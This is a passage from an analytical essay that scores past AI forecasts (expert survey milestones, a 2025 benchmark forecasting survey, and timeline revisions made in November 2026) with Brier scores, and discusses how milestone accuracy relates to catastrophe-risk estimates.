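Levermore counted ten of the 32 milestones as reached. The researchers' probabilities added up to about nine, so as a group their timing was about right overall. Judging some tasks was subjective, and Levermore's 90% range for the count was 7 to 15. Laboratories may also have reached some milestones in private. Progress was faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in game playing and robotics.

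The researchers' Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 in the copy of Levermore's analysis on the AI Impacts site. Stretching or shortening all their timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have given a worse score, between 0.26 and 0.29, which is decent evidence that the overall pace they predicted was right.

It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks AI would manage first. Their forecasts scored only slightly better than giving every milestone the same 29% chance, the researchers' own average, which would have scored just under 0.22. They did much better than when Levermore shuffled them among the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. Levermore's method puts the researchers at a slight disadvantage, because it rounds their probabilities down to the last one they had named.

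### Mathematics, programming and AI research

The 2023 ESPAI round included harder tasks with later forecast dates. The dates below are the pooled forecasts from Grace and colleagues, and the judgements in the last column are rough.

| Milestone | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Very probably reached |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | By 2028 | Very probably reached |
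| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2045 | Probably reached |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2050 | Reached |

The researchers' forecast for programming was at most a year or two too late. Coding agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a basic payment site is a job of about that size. The evidence on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning GPT-2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts, though that run covered only five of the seven problems.

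In mathematics, AI advanced much faster than the researchers had forecast. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the Millennium Prize Problems, about 24 years before the researchers' date. Experts on the LEAP panel had been closer, but the most doubtful quarter of them gave a probability of 30% or less, which earns a Brier score of at least 0.49.

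Even a perfect forecaster should see half of all events arrive before their 50% dates. Checking milestones this way is also biased toward finding early arrivals, because a task that arrives twenty years early is visible now, while one that will arrive twenty years late won't count as a miss until its date has passed. Nobody can yet score the researchers' date of about 2040 for wiring a new house. Levermore avoided this bias by scoring every milestone at the same moment, whether or not it had been reached.

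AI systems are further behind in AI research than in mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A proof can be checked step by step, which probably explains part of the difference.

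### Forecasting a single year

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. These respondents resemble the more worried half of the census. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

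| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
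| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one on hacking was far off. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would not report high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny. While the survey was under way, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, which would have helped anyone who answered late.

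Forecasts about things other than benchmarks were less accurate. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

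The survey included a few forecasts about danger. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how risky its models were in several areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. (A fourth area, persuasion, dropped out when OpenAI removed the category.)

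People who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. A year of benchmark scores therefore couldn't distinguish a good forecaster who expects HLMI in 2029 from a good one who expects it in 2045, because the two may agree about the scores but disagree about how much they matter.

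### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates much closer after the results in mathematics. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

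The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

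Ege Erdil, who had publicly argued that the wait would be several decades, remains the outlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

Compared with these dates, the census median of 2030 for AI that does experts' intellectual work looks reasonable and may even be too late. Respondents answered in December 2023, before they could have seen the mathematics or the agents that now do much of the coding at AI companies. Erdil's 2040 forecast for full automation is compatible with the census median because full automation also includes physical work.

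The Singularity median of 2040 is harder to defend as a middle estimate. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, a Singularity of the kind Yudkowsky described would probably follow within a few years, well before 2040. The 2040 median would be about right only under something like Erdil's view, in which even very capable software is held back by the need for factories, robots and experiments. The medians of around 2090 from 2013 and 2014 look much worse on either view.

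Revised forecasts can't show whether the census estimates were accurate, because they are still forecasts. The people revising them also aren't independent of each other. They read the same results in the same few months, and many of them have the same readers as LessWrong. The slow progress on Epoch AI's test of AI research counts against the earliest dates, which depend on AI learning to do that research within about a year.

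### From milestones to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting milestones is weak evidence that someone's catastrophe probability is right, because that probability depends mostly on how likely HLMI is to lead to a catastrophe, which milestones don't test. Suppose two people agree that there is a 90% chance of HLMI this century, but one thinks it would lead to a global catastrophe in 2% of cases and the other in 60%. Their estimates of a catastrophe from AI are then 1.8% and 54%. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both raise the 90% to 99%, and their estimates become about 2% and 59%. They could have made identical forecasts about every benchmark and theorem, and so have identical Brier scores, and still disagree this much about catastrophe.

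Milestones can affect estimates of catastrophe risk a little. If AI arrives sooner than expected, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, so someone surprised by how fast AI had advanced by 2026 has a reason to be more worried. But among the leaders surveyed in February 2026, early dates were only weakly linked to high risk estimates.

Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast AI well over a few years also do so over decades, and forecasts of catastrophe differ in subject as well as time span. The AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark scores well a year ahead but did no better than chance on OpenAI's risk ratings. A fairer test would ask about smaller harms with near deadlines, such as deaths or financial losses from attacks that rely on AI, but no census with published results has included such a question.
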